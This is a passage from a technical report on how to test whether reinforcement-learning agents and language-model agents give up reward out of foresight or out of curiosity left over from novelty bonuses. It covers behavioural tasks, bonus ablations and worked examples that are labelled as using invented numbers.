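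The comparison can still fail if the agent's preference for novelty is very strong. An agent that always picks the less familiar machine in short games can't pick it more often in long ones. The tester would then have to make that machine look worse until the agent stopped picking it every time.

People respond to the longer horizon in both ways. Luo and colleagues combined data from 1,392 people and more than 1.2 million trials, and fitted a standard model with an *information bonus*, the number of points by which people seemed to overvalue the less familiar machine, and a measure of noise in their choices. Both were larger when six choices remained. The information bonus describes participants' behaviour, and they did not receive it as a reward.

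Luo and colleagues then asked whether the extra noise was a pattern that the simple model had missed. Neural networks described the choices better overall, but long games stayed harder to predict. When given the player's identity, the networks predicted 81.9 per cent of first free choices in short games and 75.9 per cent in long ones. The gap was already there in each person's first game, and information from earlier games didn't remove it. Choices became more predictable as a long game went on. Luo and colleagues conclude that random exploration is largely random, although influences missing from the data could explain part of it.

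Directed exploration is probably a more useful measure of foresight than random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that how people discount delayed rewards is related only to the directed kind. An agent that makes noisier choices in a long game may be exploring well, but the noise alone is weak evidence of how far ahead it looks.

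### What language models do with a longer horizon

Researchers gave a written version of the Horizon Task to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2022. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) then included the task among seven psychology experiments on 35 language models. Six of the seven best-known models earned more on it than people did. Most of them simply chose the machine that had paid more, with little exploration of either kind. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model takes into account how much time it has left.

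*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) found the same weakness in the newest results. It tested eight models, most of them small and several built to choose quickly without written reasoning. All eight responded less than people did to having more choices left. This was true even of Nox, which predicted people's choices almost as well as a simple learning model fitted to those choices, and picked the better machine more often (86.0 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for the fitted model).

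Some of these models gave a different impression when asked about money. Qwen3.5-4B chose the later reward in 90 per cent of Hou's questions about delayed payments, against a reference figure of 41.5 per cent. Yet it made less use of extra time than people did in the Horizon Task. A model that chooses to wait for money may still fail to gather information that would help it a few choices later.

This failure can occur without short-sightedness. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) removed the conflict between reward now and information for later. One of four buttons showed red 90 per cent of the time, and the others half the time. A player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then named the button that favoured red. The presses earned nothing, so players gave up no reward by pressing to learn.

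People and the best models named the right button in about 61 per cent of games, while a perfect player would have done so in 67.8 per cent. Some of the errors came from choosing uninformative buttons and others from misusing the evidence. Longer reasoning reduced the models' losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from poor button choices by only 3.0. Every model lost more from poor button choices than people did. Models can be bad at seeking information even when they give up no reward to get it, and a tester who saw the same weakness in the Horizon Task could mistake it for a low γ.

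*Failing to Explore* (2026) found a similar problem in search tasks, where simple programs that explored first and then used what they had found consistently beat the language models tested. In one task, a small Qwen model often spent most of its remaining attempts near the first peak it found.

A test's layout can also make a model seem to lack curiosity. In another of Hou's tasks, four models stopped gathering information immediately in all 23,750 episodes, even though gathering it was free in that version. The option to stop was always first in the list, so the models may have preferred whichever option came first. Testers should vary the order before drawing conclusions about curiosity or foresight.

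These experiments didn't compare models trained with and without a novelty bonus, so they can't show how much curiosity such a bonus leaves behind. For the models they tested, the more likely error is that poor exploration leads researchers to underestimate how far ahead a model looks.

### A sacrifice test without novelty

The simplest way to keep curiosity from affecting a sacrifice test is to give the agent nothing to discover. Krueger and colleagues did this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, a single agent plays, and its previous action takes the place of the other player's.

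| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point, so it is worthwhile when γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5.

Krueger and colleagues counted a learner with γ = 0 as failing the test if it cooperated more often than it defected, and some of their Q-learning agents failed this way. If an agent's previous action were equally likely to be either one, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually gets −½ when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so it can come to estimate a higher value for cooperating.

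Learners also failed under population-based training, the outer layer that replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. One cause is that learners are selected on their performance after several steps, by which time those that cooperated have received the benefit. To test this, the team replaced the selection with an outer layer that maximised reward over the whole interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

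Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, however. Krueger and colleagues think it was exploiting the same correlation as Q-learning.

They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the game at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. With this remedy, cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although it still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and an interval of one step.

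None of the cooperation in this test can come from seeking new places, because the agent has the same two actions at every step and receives no observation that could be unfamiliar. A count bonus would fade as the agent repeated both actions. Even if the count kept restarting, the bonus would favour whichever action the agent had used less, which could push cooperation towards half of all choices but not above it. Random actions would also produce cooperation about half the time. A rate of 80 or 90 per cent needs another explanation, though the Q-learning results show that the explanation need not be foresight.

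The original game tests only whether an agent gives weight to the next step. A tester could look for longer horizons by delaying the benefit of cooperation, after giving the agent enough practice to learn the delay. With the same payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile if γ is above 0.87 for a delay of 5 steps, 0.966 for 20 steps and 0.993 for 100 steps.

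## What removing the bonus can and cannot show

The tests in the previous section vary the choices that a finished agent faces. A developer who controls an agent's training can also run an intrinsic-reward ablation, which removes the novelty bonus and checks whether the agent still gives up reward. Depending on when and how the developer removes the bonus, the sacrifice can stop even if the agent was looking ahead, or continue even if curiosity caused it.

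### Four experiments

Suppose an agent that trained with a bonus gives up 1 unit of reward to enter a corridor. There are four main ways to remove the bonus, and each tests something different.

| Experiment | Question |
|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch without the bonus | Did the agent need the bonus to learn to enter the corridor? |
| Continue training on task reward alone | Is task reward enough to keep the agent entering it? |
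| Switch off the bonus, or hold its input constant, in the finished agent | Does the choice depend on the bonus the agent is receiving now? |
| Train a separate policy on task reward alone, using the same experience | Would task reward teach this choice to an agent that had seen the same things? |

None of these questions is about how far ahead the agent looks, so the developer has to rule out other explanations for each answer before drawing a conclusion about that.

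### Retraining from scratch

An agent that never received a bonus can't have learned curiosity from one. If it still enters the corridor, task reward alone can produce the behaviour. If it stays out, the result is much harder to interpret, because the agent may never have found out what the corridor leads to.

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) reports this comparison on DeepSea, a task in which a small sacrifice of reward is certain to lead to a larger gain. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and moves down one row at each step, either left or right. Moving left has no penalty, and moving right has a penalty of 0.01 divided by the number of rows. Only an agent that moves right in every row reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 1. The best possible score is therefore 0.99,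 and an agent that always moves left scores 0.

The table gives average scores for A2C, a common policy-gradient method, with and without a count bonus. The averages cover five runs of 100,000 episodes each, with regular tests throughout training.

| Rows | No bonus | Count bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

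With 14 rows, the agent without a bonus did not give up 0.01 for a reward 14 steps away, more likely because it hardly ever reached the goal than because it was too short-sighted. Random choices would reach the goal about 98 times in 100,000 episodes with 10 rows, but only about 6 times with 14. A learner that has experienced only the penalty for moving right will also soon move right less often than chance. Short-sightedness is less likely because the same algorithm made almost the same sacrifice with 10 rows, and with 14 rows the sacrifice is worthwhile for any γ above about 0.62. The agent's failure to make the sacrifice therefore doesn't show how far ahead it looks.

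With 30 rows, the agent with the bonus didn't learn to reach the goal either. Its score of −0.01 means it incurred at least half of the possible penalty and got almost no reward in return. The later reward can't explain why the agent accepted the penalty here, because the agent had so little experience of that reward.

*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) includes a similar problem with two rewards. The agent starts at one end of a long, narrow room. A goal nearby gives a reward of at most 0.1, and another at the far end gives 1. An agent that explored only by varying its actions at random settled at the near goal and didn't find the far one. With a bonus-driven explorer added, the agent found the near goal and then moved on to the far one. Nothing in the first agent's experience suggested that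 a larger reward existed, so it wasn't turning one down. The same was true of the agents without a bonus in the nine-room maze.

Retraining an agent without the bonus can also remove other parts of its training. When the task reward was sparse, Li and colleagues' vision-language agent solved 74 per cent of its box-pushing puzzles with their curiosity method and 61 per cent without it. But the method also used the agent's prediction errors to train the network that processes images. The agent without it lost both the bonus and a source of visual training, and either loss could explain the lower score. Setting β to 0 while keeping the visual training would separate their effects.

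### Continuing to train on task reward

If the developer removes the bonus late in training instead, the agent keeps what it learned while the bonus lasted. The developer sets β to 0, continues training and records how often the agent still enters the corridor. If the corridor is empty, entering it now only loses reward, so the agent should enter less and less often. If the corridor leads to 10 units of reward after 20 steps, an agent with a γ above 0.89 should keep entering it.

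This result can seem to contradict the one from retraining if an agent trained without the bonus never enters the corridor, but the original agent still enters it long after its bonus is removed. The bonus may have drawn the original agent in the first few times, and training on task reward may then have taught it to return for the 10 units. If so, it now pursues a reward 20 steps away that it would never have found without the bonus. A developer who ran only the retraining experiment would wrongly dismiss this real preference for later reward as an effect of the bonus.

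This probably happens often, because bonuses are meant to help agents find distant rewards. Chen and colleagues tested a version of RND whose bonus shrank during training, on the Atari games where RND beats training without a bonus. Its average score, measured relative to training without a bonus, was 384, compared with 427 when the bonus weight stayed constant. The uncertainty in both figures was far larger than the gap between them. As the bonus shrank, the agents evidently kept collecting most of the rewards it had helped them find.

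A sacrifice can also persist because the developer hasn't fully removed the bonus. Many algorithms, including most versions of Q-learning, train on a record of past experience called a replay buffer. As Whitney and colleagues point out, programs usually calculate the bonus when the agent collects an experience and store the total reward. Setting β to 0 then changes only the new entries. If the buffer holds a million steps and the agent has taken 100,000 since the change, nine tenths of the steps in the buffer still include the old bonuses. The developer can avoid this by storing the task reward separately.

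Even with clean data, an agent that enters the corridor every time never learns what it would have earned by staying out, so its sacrifice rate will stay flat whatever its goal is. The developer can check for this by including a second detour that never led to anything except a bonus. If the agent doesn't stop taking the second detour either, the extra training was too short or too repetitive to show anything about the corridor.

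### Switching off the bonus in a finished agent

If a frozen agent's network doesn't receive the bonus as an input, switching the bonus off can't change the agent's behaviour. An agent that was entering new corridors will keep entering them whatever its reason, so this result isn't evidence of foresight. Any novelty-seeking in the agent's weights would also remain, as it did in the frozen explorers that kept searching unfamiliar mazes.

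Switching off the bonus is informative only when the agent receives the bonus as an input while it acts, as Never Give Up does. Holding that input constant tests whether the agent is responding to it. However, a constant value that was rare in training could disrupt the agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to curiosity. It is safer to feed in the bonuses from an unrelated episode, which are realistic but don't indicate what is new in the current one.

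An experiment by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggests how strong this input's effect could be. They gave the bonus program hand-coded information about *Montezuma's Revenge*, including how many keys the player held, and cleared its memory only once every three episodes. Repeating a route from an earlier episode therefore earned less bonus. Late in training, the agent averaged 14,660 points in the first episode after the memory was cleared and 34,040 in the third, when it consistently reached the second level. It tried a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes.

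To reach the second level, the agent had to give up the 300 points it could get by opening a nearer door. The bonus program stored the routes from earlier episodes, so the bonus input probably caused the agent's behavior to change from one episode to the next. Someone who watched only the third episode would probably attribute the behavior to a long-term plan. Holding the bonus input constant would directly test whether it caused the change.

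### Never Give Up's family of policies

The full version of Never Give Up has a built-in way to turn exploration off. Its network estimates

Q(x, a, β)

which is the value of taking action a after observation x when the bonus has weight β. The program trains the network on 32 values of β, from 0 to 0.3, and tells it which one to use. To turn exploration off, the developer sets β to 0 and has the agent take the action with the highest estimated value. Unlike switching off the bonus in an ordinary frozen agent, this selects a policy that trained on task reward alone.

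The table compares the two ends of this family with the same learning algorithm trained without a bonus. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Game | Trained without a bonus | Family, β = 0 | Family, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 20.9 | 19.6 | −9.7 |
| *Boxing* | 100.0 | 99.7 | 3.8 |
| *Q\*bert* | 398,600 | 451,900 | 449,000 |
| *Pitfall!* | −5 | 7,800 | 1,300 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,300 | 10,400 | 16,800 |
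| *Ice Hockey* | 85.1 | −4.1 | −0.5 |

*Pong* and *Boxing* give unusually good evidence that a bonus makes an agent give up reward. This network wins both games at β = 0, so it has learned the skills to win, which was uncertain for the agent with a single curious policy. But it may not have learned to use those skills at β = 0.3, because the program trained each policy only on experience collected with its own β.

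In *Pitfall!*, the β = 0 policy scores thousands of points that an agent without a bonus never finds. It learned to collect them from task reward, but it used a network that was also trained on the curiosity bonus. In *Ice Hockey*, that shared training is harmful. Setting β to 0 doesn't restore the score of 85.1 that the algorithm reaches without a bonus, so it isn't equivalent to training without one. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that a single network has difficulty representing both policies when their objectives are almost opposed.

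The curious policy scored higher in *Montezuma's Revenge*, though its results varied widely between runs. Scores above about 16,000 require reaching the second level, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues think the gap between early sacrifices and later reward is too long for the β = 0 policy to learn the connection. If the sacrifices disappeared at β = 0, that would show that they depended on the bonus, but not that they were useless for the task.

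Another complication is that changing β also changes the discount factor. Never Give Up uses γ = 0.997 at β = 0, so that the task policy values distant rewards as fully as possible, and γ = 0.99 at β = 0.3, because the bonus arrives at almost every step and collecting it takes less foresight. A reward 300 steps away keeps 41 per cent of its value at the higher γ but only 5 per cent at the lower one.

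Suppose the agent can take 1 unit of reward now or wait 300 steps for 10, and the novelty it would meet while waiting is worth 1 unit at β = 0.3. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 0.5 after discounting, so waiting is worth 1.5 in total and the agent waits only because of the novelty. Now suppose a second policy is trained with β = 0 but also with γ = 0.997. The later reward alone is then worth 4.1, so this agent waits too. A tester comparing the two policies would see no change and conclude that novelty had never mattered. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train policies with all four combinations of β and γ.

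Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also retrained the agent with parts removed. Without the lifelong RND factor, its score in *Montezuma's Revenge* fell from 10,400 to 3,000, while its scores in five games with frequent rewards changed little. But this agent still received the episodic bonus, so the experiment did not test an agent without curiosity. Reducing the family from 32 policies to two, with β at 0 and 0.3, lowered the *Pitfall!* score from 8,400 to about −2. These experiments measured only game scores, so they show which parts helped the agent learn but not why it gave up reward at a given moment.

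### A separate policy on the same data

Agents trained with and without a bonus usually see different things in training, which makes them hard to compare. One solution is to train two policies on the same experience. An exploration policy receives the bonus and helps choose the agent's actions during training. An exploitation policy learns from the resulting data using only the task reward, and the developer tests this policy.

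Whitney and colleagues use an exploration policy that learns from the bonus alone. During training, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

π_task(a) · π_explore(a)

where π_task and π_explore are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a. Suppose the task policy would stay in a room 80 per cent of the time and leave 20 per cent of the time, while the exploration policy would stay 10 per cent of the time and leave 90 per cent. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so in training the agent leaves 69 per cent of the time. In a test that uses only the task policy, it leaves 20 per cent of the time. The developer must therefore be clear about which policy made the choice.

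Whitney and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary bonus in a 40-by-40 grid with one goal. They first gave every learner 20 episodes of experience from a skilled policy, which showed where the goal was. An agent without a bonus soon learned the best route, but an agent trained on the mixed reward kept exploring, even in tests. The separate task policy learned the route as quickly as the agent without a bonus, although its training data covered far more of the grid than the data collected with the ordinary bonus. Since every learner started with evidence of the goal, the bonus is a much likelier cause of the mixed-reward agent's wandering than ignorance of where the goal was.

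This experiment isolates the effect of the bonus well when the task policy learns. But if the task policy doesn't sacrifice reward, it may have failed to learn from another policy's behaviour. Schäfer and colleagues found several such failures in DeepSea. With 20 rows, A2C agents with a count bonus averaged 0.74, while a separate policy trained with PPO on data from the same kind of explorer averaged −0.01. When Chen and colleagues adapted the approach to RND, it averaged 1.5 on a scale where a single agent with a constant bonus weight scored 427.

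Part of the difficulty is that the exploitation policy has to learn from actions it wouldn't have chosen itself. Schäfer and colleagues correct for this by weighting each action by

ρ = π_exploit(a) / π_explore(a)

If the exploitation policy would take an action 90 per cent of the time but the explorer takes it only 1 per cent, that action gets a weight of 90, so a few rare steps can dominate what the policy learns. In the reverse case, the weight is close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the step.

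Schäfer and colleagues made training more stable by penalising differences between the exploration and exploitation policies. This complicates an ablation because, if the penalty pulls the exploitation policy towards the explorer, the exploitation policy can copy the explorer's curiosity-driven behaviour without receiving a bonus. Applying the penalty only to the explorer avoids this direct copying, but the explorer may then search less widely.

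The explorer doesn't have to be good at the task. In a 10-row version of DeepSea, Schäfer and colleagues trained an explorer on the bonus alone. The explorer never scored high itself, but the exploitation policy learned from its data to make the small sacrifices and reach the goal. The exploitation policy clearly learned a useful sacrifice from task reward, after curiosity had supplied the experience it needed.

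### Controls and a worked example

Before comparing agents, the developer should check that each one can reach the later reward and has had a chance to learn its value. The developer can give an agent that chance without a bonus by starting some training episodes near the reward, or by supplying examples from a skilled policy, as Whitney and colleagues did in their grid. The agent with the bonus isn't always more competent. In another test by the same team, a tiny goal lay close to the start, and an agent that explored at random found it sooner than one with a directed explorer.

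The developer also needs several training runs for each condition, because finding a distant reward can depend on luck. If an agent has an even chance of finding it in any one run, three runs will all miss it 12.5 per cent of the time, five runs about 3 per cent and eight runs about 0.4 per cent. The results of individual runs matter as well as the average, because an average could suggest a weak preference for later reward that no individual agent has. In another of Schäfer and colleagues' tasks, an agent earns extra reward by staying at a goal for ten steps, although each step reduces its reward by 0.01. In most versions, agents trained with one method learned to stay in some runs but not in others.

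Finally, every agent should face a task in which giving up reward now is certain to bring a larger reward later. An agent that doesn't give up reward in that task may be short-sighted, uninformed or badly trained, so its failure to do so in other tasks is not evidence that a bonus caused the original agent's sacrifices.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent with γ = 0.99 gives up 1 unit of reward to enter a new corridor in 95 per cent of trials, and the corridor gives 10 units after 20 steps. The developer does eight training runs for each ablation and tests the resulting agents on two other corridors. One is familiar from training and always gives 10 units. The other is new but has a red door, and in training, corridors with red doors were always empty.

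| Agent | Enters familiar corridor that pays (%) | Enters new corridor marked empty (%) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 80 | Gives up reward in both cases |
| Retrained without the bonus | 4 | 5 | None, because it refuses even where sacrifice pays |
| Retrained without the bonus, with some episodes starting near the 10 units | 91 | 6 | Task reward can teach the useful sacrifice but not the useless one |
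| Original, after more training on task reward | 92 | 30 | Task reward sustains the useful sacrifice and is removing the other |
| Original, with its bonus input held constant | 89 | 77 | Neither sacrifice depends much on the current bonus |
| Separate policy on the same data | 88 | 7 | The same experience without the bonus teaches only the useful sacrifice |

The original agent looks at least 20 steps ahead and has residual curiosity. The developer would miss this by relying on either of the simplest ablations. Retraining without the bonus or other help makes both sacrifices look like products of the bonus, whereas holding the bonus input constant makes both look independent of it. Only comparing the two corridors, in agents that have learned how much reward the familiar one gives, separates the useful sacrifice from the useless one.

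Different numbers could have been inconclusive. If the separate policy had entered the familiar corridor only 10 per cent of the time, the developer should have suspected that it had failed to learn from the explorer's data. If the agent had still entered empty corridors 80 per cent of the time after further training, it might have met too few red doors to unlearn the habit, or it might have had novelty as a goal that it planned for. The developer can't tell a habit from a goal from an ablation alone, and would also need the behavioural tests from the previous section.

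### An ablation on a language-model agent

Researchers have begun to run these experiments on language models. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on ScienceWorld, a text-based game of school science experiments. One task is to turn on a red light bulb. A model trained without their method often tried to use the bulb immediately, although it was in another room, and kept failing in the same way.

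The EMPO² method encourages exploration in two ways. After each attempt, the model writes a one-sentence tip about what happened, and the program shows it relevant tips in some later attempts. The model also earns a bonus of 1/n, where n is the number of similar situations already in the program's memory. Some of the training removes the tips from the prompt while reinforcing the actions they led to, so the model learns to act well without them.

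The ablation used a task in which the model must find and mix paints to make a given colour. Liu and colleagues retrained the model with no bonus, with half or double the usual bonus, and with an RND bonus instead. All versions with a bonus reached a similar final score. The smaller bonus made learning slower and smoother, and the larger one made it slightly unstable. The version without a bonus levelled off at a lower score. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bonus stops the model's behaviour from becoming too uniform. In a separate comparison, the bonus kept the model's choices more varied.

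This result shows that the bonus helped the model learn one task. It doesn't show whether the model gave up reward to explore, or whether any curiosity remained after training, because Liu and colleagues measured neither. Removing the bonus also left in place other encouragements to explore. The model could still receive tips about earlier failures, and its prompt included instructions to try different actions when unsure and to look around unfamiliar rooms. A tester who saw the model explore without a bonus would have to rule out that it was following these instructions.

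The results of removing the bonus are harder to interpret for language models, because retraining one "from scratch" usually means repeating only the reinforcement learning. The model has still been pretrained to predict huge amounts of text, including descriptions of people searching rooms, asking questions and running experiments. It may therefore have learned to seek information before it ever received a bonus, and leaving the bonus out of later training would not undo that earlier learning.

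Later training on task reward won't necessarily remove this tendency either. Looking for the light bulb helps with the task, so task reward reinforces it. Even useless searching can survive under GRPO, the method EMPO² builds on, because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. If every attempt begins with the same unnecessary look around the room, that step doesn't affect which attempts score better, so training does little to make it rarer. Some developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which would help preserve its earlier habits. Liu and colleagues set this penalty to zero in ScienceWorld but used a small one in a simulated online shop.

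A developer can measure how much pretraining contributes by testing the model before reinforcement learning, with a prompt that doesn't ask it to explore. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pretrained model opens an irrelevant file in 30 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent after training on task reward alone and 55 per cent after training with a bonus. The bonus accounts for 27 percentage points of the final rate. The other 28 were probably there before the bonus, and removing the bonus could not eliminate them.
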